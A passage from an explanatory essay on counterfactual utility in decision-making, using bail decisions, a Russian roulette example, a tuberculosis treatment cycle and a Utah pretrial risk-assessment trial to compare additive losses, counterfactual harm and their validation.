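| Supervision halves the risk | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50 | 55 | 52 |

The judge detains the first defendant and releases the second. Under an ordinary loss, release and detention would rank the same way for both defendants, because each action carries the same risk for both. The additive loss treats them differently because detention is harder to justify when a milder measure would often have worked.

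### Are such preferences coherent?

Some critics argue that counterfactual values lead to absurd choices. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which a player of Russian roulette chooses between a gun with a one-in-six chance of death and one with a one-in-seven chance. The player gets 1 point for choosing the one-in-six gun and surviving when the other gun would have been fatal, and half a point for the reverse. If the two outcomes are independent, the player would survive only with the one-in-six gun 11.9% of the time and only with the one-in-seven gun 14.3% of the time. The expected scores are therefore 0.119 and 0.071, so a player who maximizes the expected score should choose the deadlier gun.

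Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make sense for bail. Suppose 83% of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 86% would avoid it under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm that the state causes. But the judge can choose release without counterfactuals, because an ordinary loss that treats each use of cash bail as more than 2.4% as bad as a rearrest would also favour it.

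Gelman and Mikhaeil proposed fixing the problem by applying the scoring rule to each action's probability of survival instead of to definite outcomes. This makes the player choose the safer gun. Koch and colleagues object that the rule can be written in two ways that give the same scores for definite outcomes but different scores for probabilities, and one of them still favours the deadlier gun.

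A different objection concerns consistency. In Sawant and Stensrud (2025), *Counterfactual Harm*, a hypothetical patient with latent tuberculosis has three options.

| Option | Possible results, numbered from worst (1) to best (6) |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
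| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

No matter how patients' outcomes under the different treatments pair up, strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for 50–67% of patients, weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for 50–67%, and no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for 67–83%. A patient who switched whenever the new option was at least as likely to help as to harm would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and back to no treatment.

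The cycle arises because the rule counts how many patients do better and ignores by how much. The c-statistic for benefit has the same fault. Assigning a value to each result and comparing averages always gives a consistent order. If the values are the numbers 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud also give one set of values that ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another that reverses the order. The order then depends explicitly on how bad each result is.

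Koch and colleagues do not dispute the cycle, but they show that it disappears if preferences apply to whole situations, meaning an action together with everything that would have happened under every action. Such preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, which include transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). Each comparison in the tuberculosis example involves a different pair of options, and so different situations. Applying one fixed rule to all three options at once also gives a consistent order, but the choice between two of them may then depend on the third, as in the example with two defendants.

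This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to have such preferences. A patient with tuberculosis has to choose a treatment and will experience only one of the possible results.

Koch and colleagues also explain how the positions differ in what the decision-maker cares about. Someone who satisfies the standard axioms and does not care about outcomes under the actions not taken has an ordinary loss. Someone who cares about those outcomes but not how they are correlated has an additive loss. Only someone who cares about the correlation needs information that no trial provides.

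### The Triage Score

A risk score for bail predicts what a defendant would do if released. It gives two defendants with a 40% risk of rearrest the same score, even if cash bail would lower one's risk to 10% and the other's only to 38%. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose scores that also account for what would happen under bail. A triage score gives the probability that a defendant belongs to each of four types: people who would be rearrested either way, not rearrested either way, rearrested only if released, or rearrested only under bail. If losses are additive, an analyst needs only the risk of rearrest if released and the risk under bail, not the probabilities of the four types.

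They applied the framework to a Utah trial that, like the one in Dane County, randomised whether judges saw the PSA. Across the 9,855 cases in the data, judges set no cash bail in 18% of those without the PSA and 24% of those with it. Unlike the main Dane County analysis, this one assumes no hidden confounding. The assumption is more plausible than usual here because the judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers had the same files, including the police officers' descriptions of the arrests.

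Which system did better depended on the values the researchers chose. The more heavily they penalised cash bail, the more often the results favoured showing judges the PSA. Adding a small penalty for needless bail also favoured the PSA. This effect weakened as the penalty grew, because the researchers had tied that penalty to one for releasing people whom bail would have kept from rearrest.

The analysis compares only two actions, cash bail and release. Koch and Imai's result therefore implies that an ordinary loss with suitable values could reproduce every ranking in it, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge. The framework mainly adds the outcome under cash bail, which risk scores leave out, and a way to state values in terms of regret. Imai and colleagues have not built a triage score for courts, and they say that doing so would require policymakers to choose the values carefully.

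### What each view requires of validation

Dawid and Senn argue that a model for choosing treatments needs no test of its individual counterfactuals, because no decision depends on them. The model only has to get the sign of the CATE right to decide about one patient, and rank the CATEs correctly to decide who gets a scarce drug. A trial can test both and estimate how many people would recover if doctors followed the model. Dawid and Senn think that trial participants are seldom typical of other patients, so the main open question is whether the sign or ranking still holds where doctors will use the model.

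An additive loss requires accurate predictions under every action, including those the policy rarely chooses. In the example with two defendants, the judge supervises neither, but an error in the predicted risk under supervision could still change who goes to jail. No data can show how bad needless detention is, so analysts should also report results under a range of values for that harm, as Imai and colleagues did.

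If counterfactual harm has its own weight, as in Mueller and Pearl's approach, validation usually ends with a range, and the analyst also needs a rule for choosing within it. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that different rules can lead to different decisions however much data there is. Suppose each harm counts as 1.3 cures in the two-group trial without recorded groups. Giving 100 patients the drug could then bring anything from a gain of 10 cures to a loss of 2. A doctor who wants the best guaranteed result withholds the drug, which guarantees 0. A doctor who wants to minimise the largest possible regret gives it, risking a loss of 2 to avoid missing a gain of 10. Follow-up would show that 60% of patients recover with the drug or 50% without it, but it would not show which doctor was right.
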